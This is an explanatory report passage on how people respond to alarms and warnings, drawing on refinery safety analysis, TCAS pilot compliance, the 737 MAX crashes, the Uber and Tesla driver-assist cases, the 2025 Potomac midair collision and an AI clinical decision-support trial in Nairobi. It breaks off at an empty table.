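The pharmacist would handle the diverted alerts, so no true alert would go unreviewed. If overload is the main cause of dismissal, doctors in the second and third groups should improve about equally. If the main cause is discounting, only the third group should improve much. If it is commitment to a plan, neither change should make much difference, and doctors would probably keep overriding alerts about drugs their patients already take. The trial would need to run for about a year for old habits to fade.

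Most of the methods needed to test whether fewer and truer warnings would be answered better already exist. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, a trial protocol, randomises 45 wards between active alerts and masked ones, which staff do not see. Masking would let researchers find out what happened to patients whose alerts a filter had removed. Reviewers who did not know each ward's group could judge which alerts deserved action, and the main measure would be how often doctors acted on those alerts.

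Measuring a change in harm is much harder than measuring a change in response. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a rise in the response to true alerts from 40% to 50% takes about 400 true alerts in each group. If 0.5% of true alerts end in serious harm and better responses would reduce that to 0.4%, detecting the reduction takes about 72,000 true alerts in each group. Randomising whole wards would increase both numbers, because doctors on the same ward tend to behave alike.

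## Can a person answering a warning count as a safeguard?

Engineers designing a refinery have to estimate how much protection an alarm will give, which depends on how often the person who hears it fails to respond correctly. In process plants, the usual estimate is one time in ten.

### One failure in ten

The estimate belongs to layer-of-protection analysis, a method that chemical companies have used since the 1990s. An analyst picks one event that could start an accident, such as a valve sticking open, and estimates how many times a year it happens. The analyst then multiplies this by the chance that each safeguard fails when the plant needs it. If the result is higher than the company tolerates, the plant needs another safeguard or a better one. Engineers call each tenfold reduction in the result a credit, so an operator who fails one time in ten counts as one credit.

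A person's response to an alarm can count as a safeguard only if the alarm works independently of whatever caused the problem, and the operator knows what to do and has time to do it. Knowing what to do usually means having one written action that staff have practised. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that estimates how long the operator needs to decide and act, to test whether the response should count. For example, if a tank will overflow 12 minutes after its alarm sounds, and the operator takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 4 to find the cause and 8 to walk to a valve and close it, the response takes 13 minutes and does not count, even if the operator is highly skilled.

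One reason to rely on people is that they can recognise false alarms. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017), a consultancy paper, calls human response a potentially "great safeguard", partly because operators can prevent unnecessary shutdowns. But operators who are free to dismiss alarms can also dismiss a real one by mistake.

The credit also has to cover the equipment. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies do enough to ensure that the response succeeds 90% of the time, and notes that the instrument must be in good working order. If the alarm hardware fails 5% of the time and the operator fails to answer 8% of the alarms that do sound, the combined failure rate is 12.6%, which exceeds the 10% the target allows even though each rate alone is below it.

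Analysts work in powers of ten, so one in ten is a rounded judgement that can easily be wrong under some conditions. In Amazu and colleagues' simulated alarm flood, no group had much more than an even chance of success under either model, although most participants were students.

### When the alarm shares a sensor

Suppose a tank's level transmitter sticks at a low reading once in 10 years, and the control system responds by pumping in too much liquid. An operator answering a high-level alarm fails 1 time in 10, and a separate automatic shut-off fails 1 time in 100. The expected rate of overflows is

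0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or one in 10,000 years, which is what the company tolerates. An engineer then notices that the alarm takes its reading from the same transmitter. When the transmitter sticks, the alarm stays silent and the operator fails every time:

0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year.

The risk is ten times the limit, and training would not reduce it. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a trade article from The Petro Solutions, gives the rule that an alarm must not use transmitters or other hardware linked to the original cause. Applying that rule would have caught the mistake.

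The same alarm could still be credited as a safeguard against other causes. If stuck transmitters caused only half of the dangerous fillings and stuck valves caused the rest, the operator would catch most of the fillings caused by valves, and the rate would be 0.00055 a year. An analyst therefore has to decide separately for each cause whether to credit the alarm.

On 11 December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north-west of London, stuck while the tank was filling, so the alarms that depended on it did not sound. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow but did not work. The petrol overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people. British regulators later found that the gauge had stuck 14 times in the previous three and a half months.

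### Orders to climb or descend

A TCAS instruction ought to be easier to answer than a refinery alarm. A voice tells the pilots exactly what to do, they have usually practised it, and they do not have to work out what has gone wrong. They have only 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, but the manoeuvre is simple. TCAS is designed on the assumption that pilots told to climb will start within 5 seconds and reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute.

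Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, compared this expectation with radar records from around Boston between June 2005 and January 2006. Pilots met it in only 13% of responses to climb instructions. In 63% they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they moved in the opposite direction.

Many of those pilots could probably see the other aircraft. In good weather, American controllers often let pilots keep their own distance by eye, including on parallel approaches, and TCAS cannot take this into account. Aircraft near Boston received a TCAS instruction about once every 116 flight hours, roughly ten times the rate around European airports. A pilot already watching the other aircraft may have taken the instruction for a false alarm. Ignoring it is dangerous because the other crew may be obeying TCAS, and then both aircraft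 go the same way.

TCAS relied on pilots to comply. It calculated whether to reverse an instruction as if its own aircraft's crew were following the first one. Kuchar and Drumm give this as a reason why it did not reverse at Überlingen, where the Tupolev's crew was doing the opposite of what TCAS had instructed. European researchers proposed that TCAS check what the aircraft was actually doing.

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a Eurocontrol study, examined 1,176 instructions from a year of radar data over the busiest part of Europe. It scored the responses using a strict method, based on whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed, and a lenient one, which allows for reaction time and for how quickly an airliner can change its vertical speed.

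| Scoring method | Time after the instruction | Followed | Right direction but too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 seconds | 37.9% | – |
| Strict | 12 seconds | 55.1% | – |
| Lenient | 8 seconds | 55.0% | 31.4% |
| Lenient | 12 seconds | 53.7% | 28.4% |

The strict method is unfair to some pilots. An aircraft descending at 1,000 feet a minute when TCAS orders a climb will be climbing at only about 450 feet a minute after eight seconds, even if its pilot responds as the system's design assumes. The *IFATCA IFALPA joint statement on TCAS*, from the international associations of controllers and pilots, used the strict results to warn that pilots followed only 38% of instructions correctly and moved the opposite way in 34%. Michalski and Drozdowski think the strict method may count too many opposite responses. By the lenient method, only about 5% of responses to climb and descend instructions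 went the wrong way.

In 14% to 18% of cases, pilots ignored the instruction, disobeyed it or followed it too forcefully, which is a little worse than one failure in ten. If weak responses also count as failures, pilots fail almost half the time. Whether a weak response should count as a failure depends on how close the aircraft are, although the study found that pilots who followed instructions correctly gained more vertical distance from the other aircraft.

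Pilots' own reports are consistent with the more generous reading. In EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a summary of a survey of 3,800 pilots, respondents had not followed 15% of instructions. The main reason, in 45% of those cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. If pilots mostly ignore TCAS when they can see the other aircraft, they may obey far more reliably in cloud, where they need it most. The radar study did not examine pilots' reasons. But Londner and Moss (2017) warn in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that simulations that give every encounter the same chance of a response can underestimate the risk where pilots are least likely to respond.

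Better data may follow, because IATA, the airlines' trade association, has added the lenient method to a system in which airlines share flight recorder data, according to its *Annual Safety Report* for 2025. The report also records only three mid-air collisions between 2016 and 2025, so a system can be very safe despite mediocre compliance with one safeguard when other layers keep most aircraft apart.

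### An assumed diagnosis on the 737 MAX

The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had a harder task because they had to work out what was wrong from a confusing set of symptoms. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down if a single sensor showed it was too high relative to the oncoming air. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

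Boeing classed an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), that classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counteract it immediately and follow a memorised procedure that included switching off the electric trim. A US House committee reported in 2020 that the assumed reaction time was four seconds. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

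Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controlled, but did not reproduce the faulty sensor reading that could cause this movement. In flight, the same bad reading also triggered the captain's stall warning, a shaking control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The tests therefore measured how pilots respond to only one of the fault's several symptoms.

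On 29 October 2018, the crew of Lion Air Flight 610 faced more than 20 nose-down inputs in six minutes. They countered each one, but the last few only partly, and all 189 people on board died. A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They countered several inputs before the captain switched off the electric trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and landed using manual trim.

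On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also found the right switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The recorder data suggest that the switches were no longer off when MCAS made its last input. All 157 people on board died.

All three crews responded, so they would have scored highly on a simple count of answered warnings, but none made the immediate diagnosis that Boeing had assumed. The shared sensor in the refinery example silenced an alarm, whereas the one on the 737 MAX set off several and made the original fault harder to identify.

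The NTSB noted that the FAA's guidance allowed assumptions like Boeing's but gave no clear direction on simultaneous alerts. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* quotes the NTSB's recommendation that safety assessments should consider "all possible flight deck alerts and indications". The article also reports that the NTSB did not analyse the pilots' actions, so its review cannot show how much the extra alerts contributed. The Lion Air crew were also at a disadvantage because Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual.

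### A supervisor with nothing to do

Uber's safeguard in Tempe, Arizona, was a person who was supposed to notice danger without a warning. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars was driving itself at 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat, when a woman began to cross the road pushing a bicycle. The car hit and killed her. Appicharla (2026), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, quotes the NTSB's findings. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency and relied on the operator to do so. The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

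At 45 mph a car travels about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop on a dry road in about 60 metres, so a warning at first detection might have given the operator enough time to stop. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. This ranking is debatable, because Uber had chosen a safeguard that was likely to fail. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The Uber car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of the same route.

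Many new cars rely on the driver as a safeguard. The car steers and keeps its distance, while the driver watches the road and takes over if necessary. If a steering-wheel sensor or camera detects signs that the driver has stopped paying attention, the car issues a warning. The safeguard then depends on the driver responding first to the warning and then to the hazard.

A person can answer a warning quickly and still not pay attention to the task. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, reported in 2024 on 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for about 12,000 miles. The cars issued 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. The drivers learned to respond quickly enough to stop the warnings from escalating, but the researchers thought better safeguards were still needed to make them attentive.

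The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed a review of Tesla Autopilot crashes in April 2024. It identified 59 crashes in which the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. Because these were all crashes, they cannot show how often drivers intervene successfully. Tesla had added more attention warnings in a December 2023 recall, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether those warnings were adequate.

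An attention warning can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but it does not alert them that the car is about to make a mistake. Two later investigations concern hazards that the car may give no warning of. In January 2025 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Ford's BlueCruise, which uses a camera to watch the driver's eyes, after cars using it hit stationary vehicles at night in two fatal crashes. The agency found that above 62 mph the system was designed not to respond to stationary objects detected at long range. A driver who trusted the system would have had little reason to expect this. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating reports that Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, had broken traffic laws. Some drivers complained that it gave no warning before going through a red light.

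### Letting the machine act

The Uber car was a modified Volvo, and Uber had Volvo's emergency braking disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash for the NTSB. Volvo's braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

Data from ordinary cars also favour automatic action. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared police-reported crashes and found that forward collision warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27%, while warnings with automatic braking reduced them by 50%. Cicchino did not assign the cars at random, and people who buy safety equipment may drive differently, but this matters less when comparing two groups that both bought it.

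Fighter aircraft are a more extreme case because the pilot may be unconscious. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his aircraft dived. His instructor radioed him to recover, but it was the system that pulled the aircraft out of the dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots. There is no control group to check that figure against, but it is hard to see how a warning could have helped the unconscious student.

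The system's designers put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, by which time a conscious pilot who intended to pull up would normally have done so. This limits false activations, which might otherwise lead pilots to switch the system off.

### The cost of acting automatically

A false warning can distract a crew, but a false command from an automatic system such as MCAS moves the aircraft, and the crew then have to recognise the mistake and undo it.

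Suppose a hazard arises on 10 of every million flights. Pilots who are warned fail to prevent an accident 1 time in 10, and an automatic system fails 1 time in 1,000. There would be 1 accident per million flights with the warning and 0.01 with the automatic system, plus any accidents the system causes by acting when it should not. The automatic system is safer only if its wrong actions cause fewer than 0.99 accidents per million flights. If the hazard were ten times rarer, that limit would be ten times lower. To be safer than a warning against a very rare hazard, an automatic system therefore needs an extremely low rate of harmful errors, even if the pilots are unreliable.

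Kuchar and Drumm point out that TCAS cannot detect bad weather, terrain, aircraft without transponders or the controller's instructions, any of which could make its manoeuvre dangerous. This helps to explain why it advises pilots instead of flying the manoeuvre itself. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports tests of automatic execution. Pilots flying manually followed an instruction for 96.6% of its duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Automation increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with instructions to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Training also improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

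Bainbridge's main argument was that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. But operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill to do it, and when they take over, they have a poor idea of its current state because they have not been controlling it. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, since they get the least practice.

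Stephen Casner and colleagues tested part of this in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan instruments and handle the aircraft, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Bainbridge's concern thus seems to apply more to diagnosis, which Boeing had assumed pilots would do in seconds, than to hand-flying.

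### Earning the credit

One failure in ten is a reasonable estimate for a trained operator who is already working with the system, knows the one action to take and has several minutes to take it, provided the original fault cannot have affected the alarm. A clear order, such as TCAS gives, can make up for some lack of time, but the operator should then be credited as a safeguard only on the basis of measured responses. Someone who has to diagnose an unfamiliar fault within seconds, or supervise a machine that almost never needs help, should get no credit without strong evidence. If a machine can act in those seconds, it should do so only with reliable information, limited authority and a way for the operator to override it.

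A company can test its own assumption. It would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that operators fail less than 1 time in 10, because operators who fail that often still have about a 5% chance of getting through 29 drills without a failure. Most plants see too few real emergencies for this and would have to rely on drills, including drills during simulated alarm floods if that is when the alarm is likely to sound. EUROCONTROL recommends giving pilots realistic TCAS exercises without advance notice. Plants should do the same, because people who are expecting an alarm will probably answer it faster.

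## Do the rival accident models find different causes?

Companies and regulators use accident reports to decide which safeguards to trust. If investigators reached the same findings and recommendations whether they used the layered-defence model or STAMP, the dispute over the models would matter little outside universities. One way to check is to analyse the same accident with each model. The midair collision near Washington in January 2025 is a good choice because the investigation was long and detailed, and people have already described the accident in both ways. CNN wrote that the final report described "a chain of errors", whereas the NTSB's press release *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) emphasised how the FAA and the Army managed risk.

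### Twenty-six seconds over the Potomac

At 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet, collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. This account follows the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

The jet was heading for the airport's main runway when the tower controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead. He wanted a longer gap between arrivals so that waiting aircraft could take off. To reach runway 33, the jet had to circle and cross Helicopter Route 4, which followed the east bank of the river. A helicopter over the shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

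One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, although the tower's procedures normally gave helicopters to a second controller at that hour. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew about a jet circling to runway 33. Because of radio interference, the crew did not hear the word "circling". The instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes a pilot responsible for keeping clear of an aircraft he can see. The controller approved. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away. It was one of five airplanes approaching in the dark, and each would have looked like a point of light. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet and was probably looking at the wrong light.

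The tower's conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision, with a tone and flashing letters on the radar display, while the controller was talking to a medical helicopter. About six seconds later he asked the Black Hawk's crew whether they had the jet in sight. He then told them to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The instructor again said he had an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation.

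FAA rules called for the controller to give both crews a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, an instruction such as a turn or climb. The controller gave neither crew a safety alert. The NTSB concluded that a standard alert could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision. The jet's TCAS announced "Traffic. Traffic." about 20 seconds before impact, but the jet was too low for TCAS to issue a climb or descent instruction. Its crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

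Within seconds of the conflict alert, the controller contacted one of the aircraft in conflict, but he only repeated a question its crew had effectively already answered. So he did not dismiss the alert in the usual sense, though it may not have prompted his call, since he recalled noticing the conflict while scanning the traffic.

Both false alarms and workload could have weakened his response. Controllers at the tower said they often heard conflict alerts, including for aircraft on diverging paths, and the alert looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. The display data show five separate alerts in the last 18 minutes. In a presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) called desensitisation a concern. But the NTSB pointed out that asking whether a crew can see another aircraft takes less thought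 than working out its position and a safe manoeuvre. The controller had 12 aircraft on his frequencies about 90 seconds before the collision. Workload explains a quick but inadequate response better than distrust of the alert does.

There was plenty of earlier evidence of danger. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 came within 1,000 feet of airplanes 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. The FAA was supposed to review its helicopter route charts every year but could not produce records of the reviews for Washington. In 2023 the radar facility that sent arrivals to the tower asked for a lower arrival rate. A tower manager said district management had called the request "too political".

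The final report made 50 new recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and 8 to the Army.

### The accident as a set of failed safeguards

The two analyses below are this report's own, not the NTSB's. The first lists the safeguards that could have prevented the collision, using Reason's distinction between active failures and latent conditions.

| Safeguard | How it failed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
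| Distance between the helicopter route and the approach path | The route left about 75 feet of vertical separation at best | Latent |
| Altitude limit on the route | The helicopter flew above 200 feet, and the Army had not made sure pilots knew how far altimeters could err | Both |
| Separate helicopter controller | One controller did both jobs, although others were available | Latent |
| Visual separation | The instructor said he had the traffic in sight without identifying the jet | Both |
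| Traffic advisory to the jet's crew | The controller meant to give one but attended to other aircraft first | Active |
| Conflict alert | It sounded late and did not show how serious the conflict was | Latent |
| Safety alerts to the crews | The controller asked the helicopter crew a question instead | Active |
| TCAS on the jet | It could not order a manoeuvre at that height | Latent |
| Traffic display on the helicopter crew's tablets | It could have given an alert 48 seconds before impact, but the pilots' helmets could not receive the sound | Latent |

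The list leads easily to remedies, and engineers can test some of them separately. In the NTSB's simulations, for example, a newer collision-avoidance system that gave instructions at lower altitudes cut the risk of collision by more than 90%.

The method also helps rule out faults that made no difference. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out. CNN reported that the system was turned off, but the NTSB found the transponder switched on, with settings that stopped it from broadcasting. Correcting this fault would not have given the jet's crew or the controller better information, because the jet could not receive such broadcasts and the controller already had the helicopter on radar.

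However, the table makes the protection look stronger than it was. The safety alerts and the advisory to the jet both depended on the same busy controller. Once he believed the helicopter crew could see the jet, he had less reason to use either.

The table also leaves out the decision to send the jet to runway 33. The controller had a good reason, since nine of the 16 arrivals in the half hour or so before the accident had come closer together than the four miles the tower had requested. The switch was routine, and the jet's crew was free to refuse. So an analyst looking for failures would have little reason to list the decision, although it put the jet in the helicopter's path.

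### The accident as lost control

An analyst using STAMP would start with what each person was trying to control and what they knew. The controller wanted to keep the helicopter clear of the jet, so he needed to know whether the helicopter's crew could see it. Their reply, "traffic in sight", seemed to confirm that they could. But an Army instructor who was not on the flight told investigators that he sometimes said it before he had found the other aircraft, because otherwise he might have to hold. The phrase was therefore misleading in the same way as the valve light at Three Mile Island. Asking the crew again could not correct the controller's mistaken belief.

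He also could not have known that the helicopter crew had missed the words "circling" and "pass behind". The jet's crew could not hear the helicopter's replies, because airplanes and helicopters used different frequencies.

The tower supervisor was also mistaken about the traffic. He said that in the hour before the accident the tower had been handling "one helicopter at a time", but the recordings show that the controller had three to five several times in the last 20 minutes. The supervisor had been supervising for more than two hours, and no rule required him to take a break. In 2023 the tower had stopped requiring supervisors to log when they combined the two control positions, and in 2024 it stopped requiring them to record why. Managers therefore had less information about how often one controller was doing both jobs, or whether there was a good reason.

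The FAA's oversight had similar weaknesses. In June 2022, on their first day of evaluations, outside inspectors found 33 items that did not comply with the rules. They and the tower's managers then agreed to suspend the inspection, and the inspectors helped the tower with an internal review instead. This replaced an independent inspection with a self-assessment, though it may have been useful to the staff.

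STAMP also identifies an interaction that the list of safeguards misses. Sending a jet to runway 33 and letting a helicopter use Route 4 were each safe alone, but doing both at once was dangerous without a procedure to keep the aircraft apart.

But more feedback would not have solved everything. District managers received the request for a lower arrival rate and, by the tower manager's account, rejected it for political reasons. An analyst can show that decision in a control diagram, but explaining it requires evidence about the pressures on those managers. The analyst also risks including every faulty measurement. A tower manager complained in 2018 that a new counting method had cut the tower's recorded helicopter traffic by 70% although actual traffic had not changed. The FAA downgraded the tower that year, which made it harder to recruit controllers, but the NTSB could not directly link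 the downgrade to the collision.

### Where the two analyses differ

| Finding | As failed safeguards | As lost control |
|---|---|---|
| The helicopter route was too close to the approach | Easy to find | Easy to find |
| TCAS could not order a manoeuvre so low | Easy to find | Findable, as a missing command |
| Switching runways created the conflict | Hidden | Easy to find |
| "Traffic in sight" was unreliable information | Partly hidden, because it looks like one pilot's error | Easy to find |
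| The supervisor misjudged the traffic | Partly hidden behind the combined positions | Easy to find |
| Some safeguards depended on the same person | Hidden unless the analyst checks for it | Easy to find |
| How much a better alert would reduce the risk | Easy to ask, and sometimes to measure | Hidden |
| Managers rejected a lower arrival rate | Findable, but not explained | Findable, but not explained |

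Both analyses support the most urgent remedy, which was to separate the helicopter route from the approach. The 75-foot gap between them was an obvious problem even without an accident model. In March 2025, three days after an urgent NTSB recommendation, the FAA removed that section of Route 4 from its charts.

The models differ more on secondary remedies. The list of safeguards suggests better alerts in the cockpit and tower, while the control analysis suggests recording why supervisors combine positions and giving them a way to assess risk during a shift. The NTSB recommended all of these, so one investigation can reach both sets of findings without choosing between the models.

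Considering interactions also helps when choosing remedies. The NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate putting helicopters and airplanes on the same frequency when one controller handles both. Crews would then hear one another, but they would also block one another's transmissions more often, so the NTSB also recommended equipment that warns people when a transmission may have been blocked.

This exercise is a weak test of the models. Both analyses use facts that the NTSB had already collected, and the second benefited from the first. An investigator using STAMP from the start might have asked different questions in the interviews.

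### Comparisons by researchers

Published comparisons have some of the same weaknesses. Most include AcciMap, a diagram based on Rasmussen's work. It arranges causes by level, from government down to equipment and surroundings, and joins them with arrows.

Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012), in *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, used AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP to analyse the deaths of six students and their teacher in the Mangatepopo gorge in New Zealand, and reported significant differences between the results. They recommended AcciMap for future work, but with a list of failure types suited to the activity under study. This compromise would combine AcciMap's freedom to draw connections with something like the fixed categories of HFACS.

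In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) used the 2007 derailment of a passenger train at Grayrigg in north-west England to compare AcciMap and STAMP with a model the ATSB had developed from Reason's. They found that all three could take a systems approach, but that STAMP expressed the ideas of systems theory most clearly and the other two presented the findings more concisely. They concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still viable. This supports Hopkins's view that critics have exaggerated the gap, although the ATSB's version is more detailed than the simple cheese diagram most people know.

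*Through a different lens* (2012) analysed a truck-train collision at Kerang, Australia, that killed 11 rail passengers. It used AcciMap, STAMP and a third systems method, and argued that such methods explain road accidents more exhaustively. But without a layered-defence analysis of the same crash, readers cannot tell how much the systems methods added.

Another comparison is more informative because different teams did the analyses. It covered four published studies of the same accident, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP. The causes found by the two STAMP teams overlapped by 65%, compared with 38% for the two AcciMap teams. The overlap between the methods was as low as 8%.

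This suggests that the choice of method largely determines the causes people find, but with only two teams per method, the difference between 65% and 38% may reflect the teams more than the methods. The overlap also depends on wording and detail, because one team may list "poor training" where another lists three missing lessons. AcciMap and STAMP are both on the systems side of the dispute, so much of the disagreement is within that side.

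### Whether analysts agree

If two analysts using the same method find different causes, a difference between methods is hard to interpret. Analysts using HFACS should agree more often because they choose causes from a fixed list.

The evidence on whether HFACS is reliable is mixed. In 2016 Awatef Ergai and colleagues asked 125 safety professionals, who had just completed a two-day course, to assign 95 causes of real accidents to its 19 categories. The researchers judged the method reliable, both between people and when the same people repeated the task two weeks later. In 2010, however, Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock found that air traffic controllers using the Australian Defence Force's version agreed too little on individual categories for it to be reliable at that level.

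Both results come from people with a prior interest. Shappell and Wiegmann, who created HFACS, were among Ergai's co-authors, and Shorrock had already criticised the way investigators used Reason's model. The tasks also matter, because Ergai's participants received a list of causes and did not have to decide which facts in an accident report counted as causes. At Washington, that step would include deciding whether the switch to runway 33 was a cause.

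Simple percentages can also exaggerate agreement. Suppose two analysts each say that "decision error" was present in 90% of accidents. Even if they chose at random, they would agree

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

or 82% of the time. Agreement of 85% would therefore be only slightly better than chance. Researchers correct for this with measures that give 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In this example the corrected figure would be about 0.17.

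*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, compared three systems methods, namely AcciMap, the newer AcciNet and the accident-analysis version of STAMP. It found no meaningful difference overall in how consistently people repeated their own analyses. The same team's *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* tested validity, meaning whether the methods produce the right answers. It concluded that researchers still had to demonstrate that these methods work as expected. Nobody has an independent list of an accident's true causes, so such tests have to use a reference analysis, which may be wrong.

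### What people knew beforehand

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who had read that the British won gave it 57%, although Fischhoff had asked them how likely it had been beforehand.

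Knowing the outcome also changes how experts judge other people's work. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had been injured. The care described was the same, but some reviewers read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent. When the injury changed from temporary to permanent, the share who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

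The same bias could affect judgements about Washington. After the collision, 348 encounters within 500 feet look like an obvious warning, but a reviewer in 2024 could not have told from the count alone how high the risk of collision was. About 350 encounters without a collision are statistically compatible with almost no risk, or with a risk as high as 1 in 120 per encounter. The case against the FAA is stronger where it does not depend on knowing the outcome. Anyone could have calculated the 75-foot gap before the accident, and the rules already required an annual review.

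Neither model removes hindsight bias. A fairer test of both would be to give analysts anonymous records from several airports, including Washington's up to the end of 2024, and ask which airport they would change first.

Researchers have not shown that either model can predict accidents, partly because most analyses start with an accident that has already happened. Analysts can use STPA to look for hazards in advance, but it produces a list of possible accidents without estimates of how likely each one is.

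Testing predictions directly would take many accidents. If a method picked out the tenth of airports it rated riskiest, one collision in ten would happen at those airports by chance alone. If the true figure were two in ten, researchers would need about 80 collisions to distinguish it from chance. They would have to use close calls instead, after first checking that airports with more close calls also have more collisions.

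## Does AI change how warnings are handled?

Most of the warnings described so far came from instruments that compare a reading with a threshold or software that follows fixed rules. Hospitals, security teams and software companies now also use large language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text) to point out possible mistakes. The same models can work as "agents" that write code and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so people increasingly also have to respond to warnings about the AI itself.

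One view is that AI changes very little, because the people who receive the warnings have the same limits as before. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine sailor who monitors the vessel's computer network while doing other jobs. An AI system explains its alerts in writing, but the explanations arrive faster than anyone can read them. Some alerts call for repairs that the crew cannot make at sea, and others never clear because they come from the way the system was installed. Conklin and colleagues expect the sailor to start ignoring the display, as nurses and security analysts do. The paper proposes a design and does not measure how sailors behave, so it shows only that the older explanations could apply to AI.

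The other view is that AI takes away some of what people need to judge a warning. In many of the alarm experiments, participants knew how often the alarm was right or could learn it from feedback. Someone using a language model often has neither advantage, since its accuracy varies from one question to the next and can change when the company replaces the model. A language model also gives reasons for its advice, and these can sound just as plausible when the advice is wrong. When one AI system checks another, both may make the same mistake.

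### Traffic lights in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. In January 2025 it introduced a new version of a tool called AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check a clinician's notes during the visit. A green tick meant the tool had found no problem, and a yellow bell marked moderate concerns that the clinician could choose to open. A red warning popped up for a serious concern. The clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing, but could leave the decision unchanged.

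*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran the tool without showing them the results, so the researchers knew which warnings those clinicians would have seen. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table gives approximate error rates after the first month, calculated from the published reductions.

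| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
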